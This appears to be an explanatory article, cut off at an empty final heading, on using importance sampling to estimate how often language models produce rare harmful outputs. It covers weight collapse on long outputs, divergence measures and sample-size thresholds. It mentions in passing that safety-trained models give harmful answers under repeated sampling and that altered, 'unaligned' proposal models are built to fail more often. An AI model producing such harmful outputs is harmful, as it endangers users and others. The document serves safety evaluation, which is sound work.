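# When importance sampling fails to estimate rare language model failures: weight collapse, diagnostics and long outputs

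## What is a failure probability, and how does importance sampling estimate it?

Importance sampling is a way to estimate an average under one probability distribution using samples from another. Statisticians and engineers use it for events too rare to wait for, such as the collapse of an insurer or a regional blackout. In the last few years, AI safety researchers have used it to estimate how often a language model gives outputs it should almost never give, such as working instructions for a weapon or a command that wipes a production database. They sample from an altered version of the model that fails far more often, then multiply each sample by a weight that corrects for the alteration. Each weight is a product with one factor for every token (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). On long outputs, the weights can become so uneven that one or two samples determine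 the whole estimate, which researchers call weight collapse. How long an output can be before the estimate becomes unreliable depends on the details of the method, including what it measures.

### The failure probability

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and everything written so far. The sampling software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it picks an end marker or the output reaches a length limit. A fixed model with fixed decoding settings, such as the temperature (which controls how random the picks are), therefore defines a probability p(y) for every complete output y to a given prompt.

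The model whose failures somebody wants to measure is the base model. The name describes only its role: it may well be a fully safety-trained assistant. The failure event E is the set of outputs that count as failures, and Φ(y) equals 1 for outputs in E and 0 for all others. The failure probability μ is the total probability of the failing outputs:

μ = Σ p(y) Φ(y), with the sum running over all outputs y

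*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) both study the failure probability μ for one fixed prompt at a time. Either a simple rule, such as whether a certain token appears, or a judge can decide Φ. Angell and colleagues use a grading model that scores outputs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. μ therefore depends on the model, the prompt, decoding settings such as temperature, and the definition of failure, including how strict the judge is.

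The Alignment Research Center (ARC) post *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* estimates a different quantity that often goes by a similar name. This quantity is how often a model's next token is a particular one when prompts are drawn from a specified distribution. The model runs at temperature 0, so it always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and all the randomness is in the prompt. The probability of the token is therefore either 0 or 1 for any single prompt, and importance sampling means drawing unusual prompts instead of unusual outputs.

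The failure rate of a deployed model is the average of μ over the prompts that users send. This average can conceal large differences between prompts. If one prompt in a million had μ = 0.5 and the rest had μ = 0, the average would be 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is not the value of μ for any prompt. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, with no adversarial intent, can shift μ by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise value for one prompt is a poor predictor of μ for similar prompts. Weight collapse on long outputs particularly affects the fixed-prompt quantity, because its weight is computed over the tokens of the output.

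### Why tiny values matter, and what they cost to measure

Low but non-zero failure probabilities seem to be common. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a prompt built to defeat the safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The share rose from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. The ranking of models can also change with the number of samples, as Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until there were about 1,000 samples per request.

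Rare failures still happen in a product with many users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If each user sent one prompt a week, and each prompt had a failure probability of μ = 10⁻⁹, the expected number of failures would be 1.2 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁹ = 1.2 a week. One prompt a week is a cautious assumption, because UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that users were already sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025.

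The obvious way to measure μ is naive Monte Carlo: sample N outputs from the base model and report the fraction that fail. Each output is a biased coin flip with variance μ(1 − μ), so the fraction has variance μ(1 − μ)/N. Dividing its standard deviation by μ gives the relative standard error:

√((1 − μ) / (Nμ))

For small μ, the relative error is close to 1/√(Nμ), where Nμ is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or N ≈ 100/μ.

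With μ = 10⁻⁴, that requires a million outputs. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 outputs per request. At that μ, a batch of this size would contain one failure on average, the relative standard error would be about 100%, and 37% of such batches would contain no failures. With μ = 10⁻⁹, about 10¹¹ outputs are needed, as Owen (2018) calculates in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*. At 500 tokens each, that is fifty trillion tokens for a single prompt. A batch of 10,000 at this μ would almost always give an estimate of zero.

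### Sampling from another model

Importance sampling replaces the base model, for the purpose of drawing outputs, with a proposal q under which failures are common. The derivation takes one line. Multiply and divide each term of the sum by q(y):

μ = Σ p(y) Φ(y) = Σ q(y) · (p(y)/q(y)) · Φ(y)

The right-hand side is an average under q. Write w(y) = p(y)/q(y) for the importance weight, draw N outputs y₁, …, y_N from q, and the estimator is

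μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(yᵢ) Φ(yᵢ)

Each term has mean μ under q, so μ̂ also has mean μ for any N, which makes it an unbiased estimator. For example, suppose the base model fails on one in a million outputs, and the proposal makes every failing output 500,000 times as likely, so it fails half the time. Each failing sample then has weight 2 × 10⁻⁶ and each harmless sample contributes zero. About half the samples fail, so the average is close to 10⁻⁶.

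The derivation requires q(y) to be above zero for every failing output that the base model can produce. If q is zero for some of these outputs, the proposal never generates them, and μ̂ converges to the probability of the remaining failures only. Angell and colleagues require the stronger condition that q be positive wherever p is, including for harmless outputs. Owen calls this a safe harbour, because it covers every possible failure event at once. Language models normally give every token some positive probability, so either condition is easy to meet, but truncated decoding can break both. If the software that samples from the proposal keeps only the top 50 tokens at each step and the base model runs without that limit, the proposal may be unable to generate some failures.

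The weight of a whole output follows from the way models write. Since p(y) is the product of the base model's probabilities for each successive token, and q(y) is the same product for the proposal, the ratio splits up token by token:

w(y) = Π p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) / q(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to the length of the output

An evaluator samples an output from q, runs the base model over the finished text to get its probability for each token, and adds up the differences in log probability to get the log of the weight. If the base model opens its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" one time in a thousand and the proposal does so half the time, that first token contributes a factor of 0.002 to the weight. If the proposal then gives the next token probability 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.8, the weight is multiplied by about 0.89. Every later token contributes its own factor, so even small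 disagreements between the two models affect the weight.

### The perfect proposal

Some proposals are much better than others, and theory identifies the best one. It is the base model's own distribution restricted to the failure event:

q*(y) = p(y) Φ(y) / μ

This proposal produces only failures, with the same relative probabilities as under the base model. Every output y it produces has weight p(y)/q*(y) = μ, so a single sample gives μ exactly and the estimator has zero variance.

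Nobody can sample from q* directly. Its formula contains the unknown μ, but the larger obstacle is generating outputs one token at a time. A sampler would have to multiply the base model's probability for each candidate token by the factor by which that token changes the chance of an eventual failure. This requires the prefix value of each partial output, which is the probability that the base model goes on from there to fail. Yang and colleagues point out that the prefix value before the first token is μ itself, and that computing prefix values exactly means summing over all continuations. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which makes about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of only ten tokens. Running the base model and keeping only the outputs that fail does produce samples from q*, but each sample takes 1/μ attempts on average, as in naive Monte Carlo. Practical proposals, such as models with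 steered activations or retrained weights, are attempts to get near q* with less computation.

### Why the plain estimator is available

Many treatments of importance sampling start from a harder position. In Bayesian statistics, a central application for LLorente and Martino (2025), in *Optimality in importance sampling*, the statistician usually cannot sample from the distribution of interest and knows its density only up to an unknown constant. The usual remedy is the self-normalised estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights in place of N:

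μ̃ = Σ w(yᵢ) Φ(yᵢ) / Σ w(yᵢ)

Self-normalized importance sampling cancels any unknown normalizing constant. Language models have no such constant, because their token probabilities sum to one at each step and the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens is the exact probability of the output. Anyone with access to both models' token probabilities can therefore use the plain estimator, provided those probabilities reflect the decoding settings in use.

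This is an advantage for rare failures, because the self-normalised estimator is biased at any finite N and needs q to cover the harmless outputs as well as the failures. Owen shows that its best proposal puts only half of its probability on the failure event, and that its variance cannot approach zero. For small μ, his bound gives a relative standard error of at least about 2/√N. With the perfect proposal q*, every sample is a failure, so the numerator equals the denominator and the self-normalised estimate is 1. The self-normalised estimate always stays between 0 and 1, unlike the plain one, but this helps little when the true value is 10⁻⁹.

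### Measuring the mismatch

Two measures describe how far a proposal is from the distribution it should match. The KL divergence from a to b is the average log ratio of their probabilities, taken under a and measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm):

KL(a‖b) = Σ a(y) ln(a(y)/b(y))

The chi-square divergence is the variance of the ratio a(y)/b(y), taken under b:

χ²(a‖b) = Σ b(y) (a(y)/b(y) − 1)²

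Both are zero when the distributions agree, and both depend on the order of the two.

Suppose the base model can fail on a prompt in only two ways, by answering with the single token A or the single token B, and each accounts for half of its failures. The perfect proposal q* would answer A half the time and B half the time. We can compare q* with three real proposals q that always fail but favour A.

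| Proposal's probabilities for A and B | KL(q*‖q) | KL(q‖q*) | χ²(q*‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.042 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 | 24.3 |
| 0.9999 and 0.0001 | 3.91 | 0.69 | 2,499 |

As B becomes rarer under the proposal q, KL(q‖q*) levels off just below 0.7 (it can never exceed ln 2), while the chi-square divergence grows a hundredfold from the second row to the third. KL(q‖q*) is an average under q, so B barely affects it when q rarely produces B. The chi-square divergence squares the ratio q*/q, which is so large at B that B dominates the result.

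The chi-square divergence is also what determines the variance of μ̂. Let r be the probability that the proposal fails, and let q_E be the proposal restricted to the failure event. Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts:

Var(μ̂) = (μ²/N) · ((1 − r)/r + χ²(q*‖q_E)/r)

The first part comes from samples that do not fail, and the second from failing in different proportions from the base model. Setting q = p makes r equal to μ and the divergence zero, which gives the naive Monte Carlo formula. A proposal that failed half the time in the right proportions would have a relative standard error of 1/√N, so 100 outputs would give 10% precision at any μ, even 10⁻⁹. Raising r is easier than matching the proportions. An altered model can fail in nearly every output and still give a useless estimate if it rarely produces the kinds of failure that are typical of the base model, a problem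 called under-coverage.

### Unbiased, and usually too low

An unbiased estimator is correct on average over many repetitions of the whole experiment, but an evaluator normally runs the experiment once. With the last proposal in the table and N = 100, token B never appears in 99% of runs. Every sample in those runs is an A with weight just over μ/2, so the estimate is about half the true value. In nearly all the remaining runs, B appears once with a weight of 5,000μ, and the estimate is about 50 times too high. The estimates average to μ across runs, but no single run gives an estimate close to μ. If B accounted for 90% of the base model's failures instead of half, the estimate in 99% of runs would be about a tenth of the true value, even though all 100 weights would be identical and look stable.

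The errors are lopsided because the estimate is never negative and its mean is μ. By Markov's inequality, it can be ten times too high in at most one run in ten, but it can be ten times too low in almost every run, which is the worse error for a safety evaluation.

In an example with only two dimensions, Owen estimates the probability that at least one of two independent normal variables exceeds 6. An adaptive method, with ten rounds of 1,000 samples, moved its proposal towards the region where one variable exceeds 6, missed the region where the other does, and underestimated the probability by about half. With language models, the failure regions are harder to list. An agent might delete a database through many different command sequences, and Yang and colleagues warn that a proposal can learn to fail by routes that the base model would hardly ever take, while under-covering the routes the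 base model is more likely to take. A finite batch contains weights only for the routes that the proposal took.

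## Why do importance weights collapse on long outputs?

The weight of an output is a product of one ratio per token, so its logarithm is a sum:

ln w(y) = Σ ln( p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) / q(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ), for t = 1 to L

Here L is the number of tokens in the output. Most terms are small. For example, if the base model gives a token probability 0.50 and the proposal gives it 0.57, the term is −0.13. Some terms are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel, and the spread of the sum grows slowly with L. If the terms were independent and each had standard deviation s, the sum would have standard deviation s√L.

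The estimator averages the weights, not their logs. If two outputs' log weights differ by 1, their weights differ by a factor of 2.7, and a difference of 10 gives a factor of about 22,000. A modest spread in log weights can therefore leave most samples with almost none of the total weight.

### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose an output is a series of independent choices between two tokens, A and B, which could be interchangeable words such as "big" and "large". The base model samples each token with probability 0.5. The proposal samples A with probability 0.57 and B with probability 0.43. Each A then multiplies the weight by 0.5/0.57 ≈ 0.877, and each B by 0.5/0.43 ≈ 1.163.

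Under the proposal, the average ratio is exactly 1. The average squared ratio is

0.57 × (0.5/0.57)² + 0.43 × (0.5/0.43)² ≈ 1.02

so the chi-square divergence is about 0.02 per token. Because the choices are independent, the average squares multiply, and the mean squared weight of a whole output is 1.02 to the power L. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, derive the same rule for any pair of distributions built from independent, identical components.

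They also connect the mean squared weight to the effective sample size (ESS), which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. ESS equals N when all N weights are equal and 1 when a single sample holds all the weight. As N grows, ESS/N approaches one divided by the mean squared weight. We can call this limit the population ESS ratio.

| Output length in tokens | Standard deviation of log weight | Typical weight | Mean squared weight | Population ESS ratio |
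|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 3.1 | 0.007 | 20,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2,000 | 6.2 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The disagreement per token is the same in every row. With 10,000 samples, the ratio predicts an ESS of about 3,700 at 50 tokens and about 0.5 at 500 tokens. A batch's ESS can't be below 1, so the second figure indicates that 10,000 samples are far too few for the limit to apply.

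### The outputs that the proposal misses

The average weight is 1 at every length, yet the typical weight at 2,000 tokens is three billionths. The rest of the average comes from rare outputs with many more B's than the proposal usually produces. About 43% of the proposal's tokens are B's, compared with 50% for the base model. At 50 tokens, the proposal averages 21.5 B's and the base model 25, a gap of one standard deviation of the proposal's count, so the proposal often produces outputs that are typical of the base model. The gap grows to 3.2 standard deviations at 500 tokens and 6.3 at 2,000 tokens, where the averages are 860 and 1,000 B's. About half of the base model's 2,000-token outputs contain at least 1,000 B's, but the proposal would produce such an output only about once in five billion draws.

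If every output counts as a failure, then μ = 1 and the estimate μ̂ is the average weight. In a batch of 10,000 outputs of 2,000 tokens each, the most B's in any one output would be around 945, and fewer than 1% of the base model's outputs have so few. The batch therefore contains almost no outputs typical of the base model, and in most batches the estimate would be below 0.05. The estimator is still unbiased because an occasional batch contains a huge weight.

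The mean squared weight depends on even rarer outputs, those with about 57% B's. At 500 tokens that is 285 B's, which the proposal would produce less than once in a billion draws. A batch of 10,000 draws would almost never include such an output, so its ESS would be much higher than the population ratio suggests, and its estimate would usually have the right order of magnitude. The mean squared weight therefore measures variance exactly but overstates the error of a typical run, and the number of samples needed for a usable estimate has to be calculated separately.

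### The collapse theorems

Weather forecasters met this problem well before anyone applied importance sampling to language models. In a particle filter, a forecaster runs many simulations of the atmosphere and weights each one by how well it fits new measurements. This is importance sampling with the forecast as the proposal, and if measurement errors are independent, the weight is again a product with one factor per measurement. Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008) showed in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* that the largest normalised weight, which is the heaviest sample's share of the total weight, tends to 1 as the number of dimensions d grows, unless the number of samples N grows extremely fast.

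The argument starts from the log weight, which is a sum of many comparable terms. For large d, the log weight is therefore roughly normal, and we can write it as a constant plus τZ, where τ is its standard deviation and Z is a standard normal variable. When the components are independent and alike, τ grows in proportion to √d.

The largest of N standard normal draws is close to √(2 ln N), a result from extreme-value theory. This is 4.3 for N = 10,000 and only 6.1 for N = 100 million. The gap between the largest and second-largest draws averages about 1/√(2 ln N), so it shrinks slowly as N grows. On the log-weight scale, the gap is τ times as large, or τ/√(2 ln N). Once τ is much larger than √(2 ln N), the largest weight exceeds the second largest by a large factor and also exceeds the sum of all the others.

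In a 2011 review of this work, Snyder, in *Particle filters, the “optimal” proposal and high-dimensional systems*, gives the result as a formula for the largest normalised weight w_max:

E(1/w_max) ≈ 1 + √(2 ln N)/τ

The formula is accurate only when the last term is small, which in the two-token example requires outputs longer than 2,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, τ is about 20, and with 10,000 samples the formula gives 1.22, so one sample would typically hold around 80% of the total weight. Using ten thousand times as many samples would raise the value only to 1.31. To keep the value constant as τ increases, N has to grow like exp(τ²/2), which is exponential in output length if each token adds the same variance.

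The normal approximation is the delicate part of the proof because it must hold as far out as the largest of N draws, while central limit theorems are mainly accurate near the middle of a distribution. For general independent and identically distributed components, Bengtsson and colleagues proved collapse when ln N grows more slowly than the cube root of d and the terms of the log weight have light tails. In the fully Gaussian case, they argued that collapse occurs whenever ln N grows more slowly than d itself. They also showed that the weighted averages converge to the right answer when ln N grows faster than d, so for Gaussian systems the requirement that N grow exponentially with d is close to exact.

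Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008), in *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions*, proved most of that Gaussian argument. They assumed that the measured signal's variation, relative to the measurement noise, lies between two fixed positive limits in every direction, and that the average variance of the terms converges to a positive value. Under these assumptions, the largest normalised weight tends to 1 if (ln N)(ln d)/d tends to zero. This is the threshold the earlier paper conjectured, apart from the slowly growing factor ln d.

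In simulations, the weights collapse even at quite low dimensions. Bengtsson and colleagues increased the dimension d from 10 to 100 while raising the number of samples N from 316 to 100,000, and ran each setting 400 times. The largest weight still moved towards 1. They also tried measurement noise with very heavy tails, which another researcher had proposed as a remedy. This slowed the collapse but did not prevent it at 400 dimensions with 3.2 million samples. Snyder ran 1,000 simulations at 160 dimensions with N fixed at 1,000, and in more than 400 of them the largest weight fell in the histogram bin nearest to 1.

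*Obstacles to High-Dimensional Particle Filtering* (Snyder et al., 2008) examined a system with independent Gaussian components, each measured separately, and reported that 200 dimensions require at least 10¹¹ samples. Its theory also shows that the required number of samples scales with the variance of the log weight, not with the number of dimensions as such.

### Effective dimension

Importance sampling can therefore work on a long output and fail on a short one. For the Gaussian case, Bickel and colleagues define an effective dimension as the sum over all directions of the signal's variance relative to the noise. Directions in which the measurements are uninformative add little to this sum. If the j-th direction contributes 1/j, the variance of the log weight in d dimensions grows only like ln d, so going from 1,000 dimensions to a million only doubles it. If the sum stays finite as the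 number of directions grows, the weights do not collapse. Agapiou and colleagues call claims about the role of dimension vacuous unless the term is defined. In their account, the underlying cause of collapse is that the two distributions come to have almost no typical outputs in common, as with the counts of B's above. *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* gives the same explanation.

A token adds to the spread of the weights only when the two models give it different probabilities. If both give it a probability of 0.99 or more, as they might for the last part of a long word or a closing bracket in code, the ratio of those probabilities is within about 1% of one. A thousand such tokens can add less to the spread than ten tokens where several continuations are plausible.

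Yang and colleagues point out that a longer prompt adds no factors to the importance weight, because the prompt is fixed and neither model generates it. A 10,000-token prompt with a 20-token answer gives a weight with 20 factors, one for each answer token. A long prompt can still affect the weight indirectly by changing how much the models disagree about the output.

An evaluator can also deliberately make later factors equal to one. In one of the methods that Angell and colleagues use, the altered model writes only the first part of the output and the base model writes the rest. After the switch, the proposal is the base model, so every ratio is exactly one. In the two-token example, if the altered model wrote the first 20 tokens, the mean squared weight would be 1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.5, whether the full output had 50 tokens or 2,000. This helps only if outputs still fail often enough when the base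 model finishes them.

When a rule settles the failure partway through an output, for example as soon as a forbidden command appears, the evaluator can also leave all later ratios out of the weight. The estimator remains unbiased because the product of the later ratios averages to one under the proposal, whatever the earlier tokens were. The evaluator can't do this with a judge that has to read the whole output.

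Angell and colleagues also mix the two models' probabilities at every step. In the two-token example, a half-and-half mixture picks A with probability 0.535, which cuts the chi-square divergence per token from 0.020 to 0.005. A 2,000-token output then has about the same mean squared weight as a 500-token output without mixing. Halving the difference between the proposal and the target therefore allows outputs about four times as long, but the mixed proposal produces failures less often.

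Mixing also prevents any single token's ratio from exceeding 1/α, where α is the base model's share of the mixture. But an output's weight is the product of these ratios, so its limit can still be very large. With α = 0.5, the limit for a 50-token output is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

In particle filters, too, a better proposal delays collapse but doesn't prevent it. Snyder compares the ordinary proposal with one that uses the new measurements to generate samples. In his example, where half of the forecast variance comes from the previous state and half from fresh noise, the better proposal reduces the variance of the log weight from 2.5 to 0.5 per dimension. It can handle five times as many dimensions, but the required sample size still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Bickel and colleagues find that raising each likelihood to a fixed power between 0 and 1 shrinks every term of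 the log weight but doesn't prevent eventual collapse.

A small disagreement at every token eventually increases the mean squared weight more than a single large one. A first token with a chi-square divergence of 1 doubles the mean squared weight once. Thirty-five tokens at 0.02 each also double it, and the doubling repeats every 35 tokens until the output ends. Agapiou and colleagues find a similar asymmetry in a Gaussian problem where a few directions are much more informative than the rest. The mean squared weight grows exponentially with the number of those directions, but only as a power of how informative each one is.

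### When later tokens depend on earlier ones

Real tokens are not independent, and how much two models disagree varies with the text so far. An exact formula still follows from the product of ratios. Let wₜ be the weight of the first t tokens, with w₀ = 1. Let cₜ be the chi-square divergence between the two models' distributions for token t, given the tokens before it.

For a given prefix, the next ratio has mean 1 and mean square 1 + cₜ under the proposal. The average of wₜ² over the possible next tokens is therefore wₜ₋₁²(1 + cₜ). Averaging over prefixes and adding up the increases from the first token to the last gives

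χ²(p‖q) = Σ E_q[ wₜ₋₁² · cₜ ], for t = 1 to L

where E_q is the average over outputs drawn from the proposal. Each step's disagreement counts in proportion to the squared weight of the prefix in which it occurs. If cₜ has the same value c everywhere, the sum equals (1 + c)ᴸ − 1, as in the two-token example, even when the tokens depend on one another.

When cₜ varies, an early mismatch can greatly amplify a later one. Suppose the base model begins 10% of its outputs as numbered lists and the proposal begins only 1% that way, so a list starts with weight 10. Suppose also that the models then disagree by 0.02 per token within lists and agree exactly everywhere else. After 500 more tokens, the mean squared weight is about 20,000. Lists make up only 1% of the samples, but each one starts with a squared weight of 100, so the later disagreement counts as if every output were a list. Averaging that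 disagreement over the proposal's outputs would give only 0.0002 per token. Compounding this average over 500 tokens and including the first token's contribution would give a mean squared weight of only about 2.

The usual per-token averages can look reassuring even when the weights of whole outputs are very uneven. These averages mostly reflect text that the proposal generates often, while the variance of the weights depends on prefixes that it samples too rarely.

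No term in the sum is negative, so the mean squared weight never falls as outputs get longer, even though a later token may bring a particular output's weight back towards 1.

### What carries over to language models

Exponential growth does not require independence or normality. If the chi-square divergence is at least c after every possible prefix, the identity implies that the mean squared weight is at least (1 + c)ᴸ. That condition is too strong for real text, where the models' predictions are often nearly identical for several tokens in a row. The mean squared weight is more likely to grow in bursts, at points where several continuations are plausible and the altered model tends to choose a different one from the base model. Steering that acts on every token can keep producing these differences for as long as the output continues.

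Dependence between tokens can also slow the collapse. Snyder notes that when a system's components are more dependent on each other, the weights behave as though there were fewer components. Similarly, when a model copies a passage or follows a template, the first few words determine what comes next and both models predict it with confidence, so only a handful of tokens out of hundreds may be uncertain. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the number of tokens alone whether the weights will collapse.

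Research on particle filters suggests that weights can also collapse when steps are not independent. In *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation*, Fearnhead and Künsch (2017) review methods for systems in which each state depends on the one before. They report that if such a method extends its samples step by step and only multiplies the weights, a few samples hold essentially all the weight after a few steps. The standard remedy is to resample between steps, copying heavy samples and discarding light ones.

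A normal distribution of log weights is plausible for long, uniform text in which no single token matters much. It is much less plausible when one early choice, such as whether to refuse, can lead to very different outputs. The log weights may then form separate clusters, and the largest weight may come from a small cluster that a normal curve fitted to the rest would not predict. In such cases, the formula for the largest weight is unreliable and can overestimate or underestimate it.

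The theorems also concern the weights of all samples, while an estimate of μ uses only the failures. A mismatch between the two distributions doesn't make the estimate worse if it changes every failure's weight by the same factor. For example, if every failing output starts with "Sure", the factor of 0.002 from that word shifts all their log weights equally and doesn't increase their spread.

The relevant divergence is therefore χ²(q*‖q_E), from the variance formula of Yang and colleagues. The prefix-weighted identity holds for any two distributions over outputs for which the ratios exist, including this pair, but an evaluator cannot compute its terms for this pair without the unknown prefix values.

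## How many samples does a reliable estimate need?

The number of samples needed depends on how often the proposal fails, how closely its failures resemble the base model's, and what counts as reliable. A reliable estimate could mean one with low variance, or one with a good chance of landing near the true value in a single run. On long outputs, the sample sizes needed to meet these two criteria can differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

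### Too few failures and uneven weights

The earlier variance formula from Yang and colleagues follows from one substitution. For a failing output, p(y) = μ·q*(y) and q(y) = r·q_E(y), where r is the proposal's failure rate. Its weight is therefore

w(y) = (μ/r) · q*(y)/q_E(y)

A sample fails with probability r, and over the proposal's failures the ratio q*/q_E has mean square 1 + χ²(q*‖q_E). The mean square of w(y)Φ(y) is then μ²(1 + χ²(q*‖q_E))/r. Subtracting μ² and dividing by Nμ² gives the relative variance:

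Var(μ̂)/μ² = (1/N) · [ (1 − r)/r + χ²(q*‖q_E)/r ]

A proposal that produced failures in the same relative proportions as the base model, but failed in only 1% of outputs, would need 9,900 samples for a relative standard error of 10%. Uneven weights among the failures can require even more samples. If a proposal fails half the time, the same precision takes 1,900 samples when the divergence is 9 and about 200,000 when it is 999.

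When the weights are very uneven, raising r from 0.5 to 1 only halves the number of samples required, whereas the chi-square divergence has no upper limit.

Uneven weights don't matter if the goal is only to find one example of a failure. Cohen (2026) points out in *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* that finding the first one takes 1/r draws on average. For sequences of independent symbols, Cohen shows that the best proposal for this search can differ from the best one for estimation. The search favours the failures that are individually most probable, while an estimate has to cover the group of failures that holds most of the total probability, even if each failure in it is very unlikely.

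### A threshold for typical accuracy

Variance is an average of squared errors, so a few enormous errors can dominate it. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) instead studies the average absolute error and the chance that an estimate is close to the truth. Its result for rare events uses D = KL(q*‖q), the KL divergence from q* to the proposal q. Let Y be a failure drawn from q*, the base model's distribution over failures. Then ln(q*(Y)/q(Y)) varies from one failure to another and has mean D.

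If N = exp(D + t) for some t ≥ 0, then

E|μ̂/μ − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2√P( ln(q*(Y)/q(Y)) > D + t/2 )

If N = exp(D − t), then for any δ between 0 and 1,

P(μ̂/μ ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P( ln(q*(Y)/q(Y)) ≤ D − t/2 ) / (1 − δ)

Both right-hand sides are small when t is large and t/2 is well above the usual fluctuation of the log ratio. The required sample size is therefore about e^D, up to a factor that depends on that fluctuation. The estimate is accurate when the sample size is well above this range and almost always too low when it is well below.

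The lower limit, N = exp(D − t), comes from the failures for which q*/q exceeds a = exp(D − t/2). These failures account for most of μ, so a batch without them gives an estimate that is too low. Because q*/q averages 1 under the proposal, each draw produces such a failure with probability at most 1/a, and the chance of seeing even one in N draws is at most N/a = e^(−t/2). The upper limit, N = exp(D + t), comes from setting aside failures with ratios above exp(D + t/2), which account for little of μ. The remaining ratios are at most exp(D + t/2), so their average has variance at most exp(D + t/2)/N = e^(−t/2).

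These bounds locate the threshold but are too loose for planning an experiment. Reducing e^(−t/4) to 0.1 requires t = 9.2, which means 10,000 times e^D samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds.

It matters that the target is q* rather than the whole base model. Agapiou and colleagues prove that the self-normalised estimator's mean squared error is at most 4/N times the mean squared weight, but this bounds the absolute error. If μ = 10⁻⁶, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹², and the bound falls below that only when N exceeds 4 × 10¹² times the mean squared weight.

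Naive Monte Carlo is the special case q = p. The ratio q*/p then has the same value, 1/μ, for every failure, so D = ln(1/μ). The threshold e^D is therefore 1/μ, which is the expected number of samples needed to see one failure. At μ = 10⁻⁶, D is 13.8 nats.

For any other proposal, D splits into two parts. Because q(y) = r·q_E(y) on failures,

KL(q*‖q) = ln(1/r) + KL(q*‖q_E)

and the threshold is (1/r)·exp(KL(q*‖q_E)). The evaluator needs 1/r draws to get one failure, and about exp(KL(q*‖q_E)) failures to get one that is typical of the base model. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, use this identity to show that r is always at least e^(−D), so a proposal with a small D must fail often. The converse doesn't hold. They describe conditions under which the expected number of failures in the sample grows without limit and the estimate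 still doesn't converge to μ.

Beh and colleagues also show that, along a sequence of increasingly hard problems, μ̂/μ converges to 1 if and only if q*(Y)/(N·q(Y)) converges to 0 in probability. This condition requires nearly all of the base model's failures to have a ratio q*/q far below N.

A low average log ratio doesn't guarantee that a small sample is enough. The earlier proposal answers A with probability 0.9999 and B with probability 0.0001, while the base model's failures are half A and half B. Its D is 3.91, which suggests a threshold of 50 samples. But the log ratio is −0.7 for A and 8.5 for B, so its standard deviation is larger than its mean. Half of the base model's failures have a ratio of 5,000, and the exact condition requires N to be much larger than 5,000. Language model failures may well come in distinct kinds like these, in which case D alone can be badly misleading.

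### Why a low variance takes more samples

In the two-token example, if every output counts as a failure, then r = 1 and D grows by about 0.0099 nats per token. At 500 tokens, D is 4.95 and the threshold e^D is about 140 samples. The mean squared weight is about 20,000, so even 20,000 samples give a relative standard error of about 100%. Chatterjee and Diaconis make the same comparison for binomial distributions and show that the sample size calculated from the variance is never smaller than e^D. Agapiou and colleagues also state the general inequality, 1 + χ² ≥ e^KL.

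The larger answer is roughly the square of the smaller. When many small mismatches add up, the log ratio under the target is roughly normal, with mean D and variance about 2D. A typical ratio is then about e^D, but the average ratio is about exp(D + 2D/2) = e^(2D). The extra factor of e^D comes from failures with ratios far above the typical one, such as the two-token outputs with unusually many B's, which almost no run contains.

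Still, 140 samples would be too few to rely on. The log ratio has a standard deviation of about 3.2 nats at 500 tokens, so the range within one standard deviation of D corresponds to sample sizes from about 6 to 3,300. With 140 samples, the estimate is below half the true value more often than not. With 3,300, it is usually within a factor of two. With 20,000, the relative standard error is 100%, but a typical run has a much smaller error than that.

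The gap between the two criteria can be infinite. Beh and colleagues analyse the chance that a standard normal vector falls beyond a distant plane, using as the proposal a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the failures. As the plane moves further away, the number of samples naive Monte Carlo needs grows as 1/μ, while D approaches ½ ln(2π/e), or about 0.42 nats. This proposal is therefore excellent by the KL criterion at any rarity, but its weights have infinite variance once the plane is far enough away. Beh and colleagues conjecture that naive Monte Carlo may converge faster once N is large enough for both methods to work. If the proposal's direction doesn't converge to that of the failures, D grows without limit as the event becomes rarer.

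According to Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, about e^KL samples are still needed when the mean squared weight is infinite but the KL divergence is finite. This can happen with text. Suppose that both models in the two-token example have the same fixed probability of stopping after each token, and that there is no length limit. The mean squared weight is infinite once the average output is longer than about 51 tokens, because the squared weights then grow with length faster than the probability of long outputs falls. A length limit makes the variance finite, but the variance can still be far too large to be useful for choosing a sample size.

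### How long can the output be?

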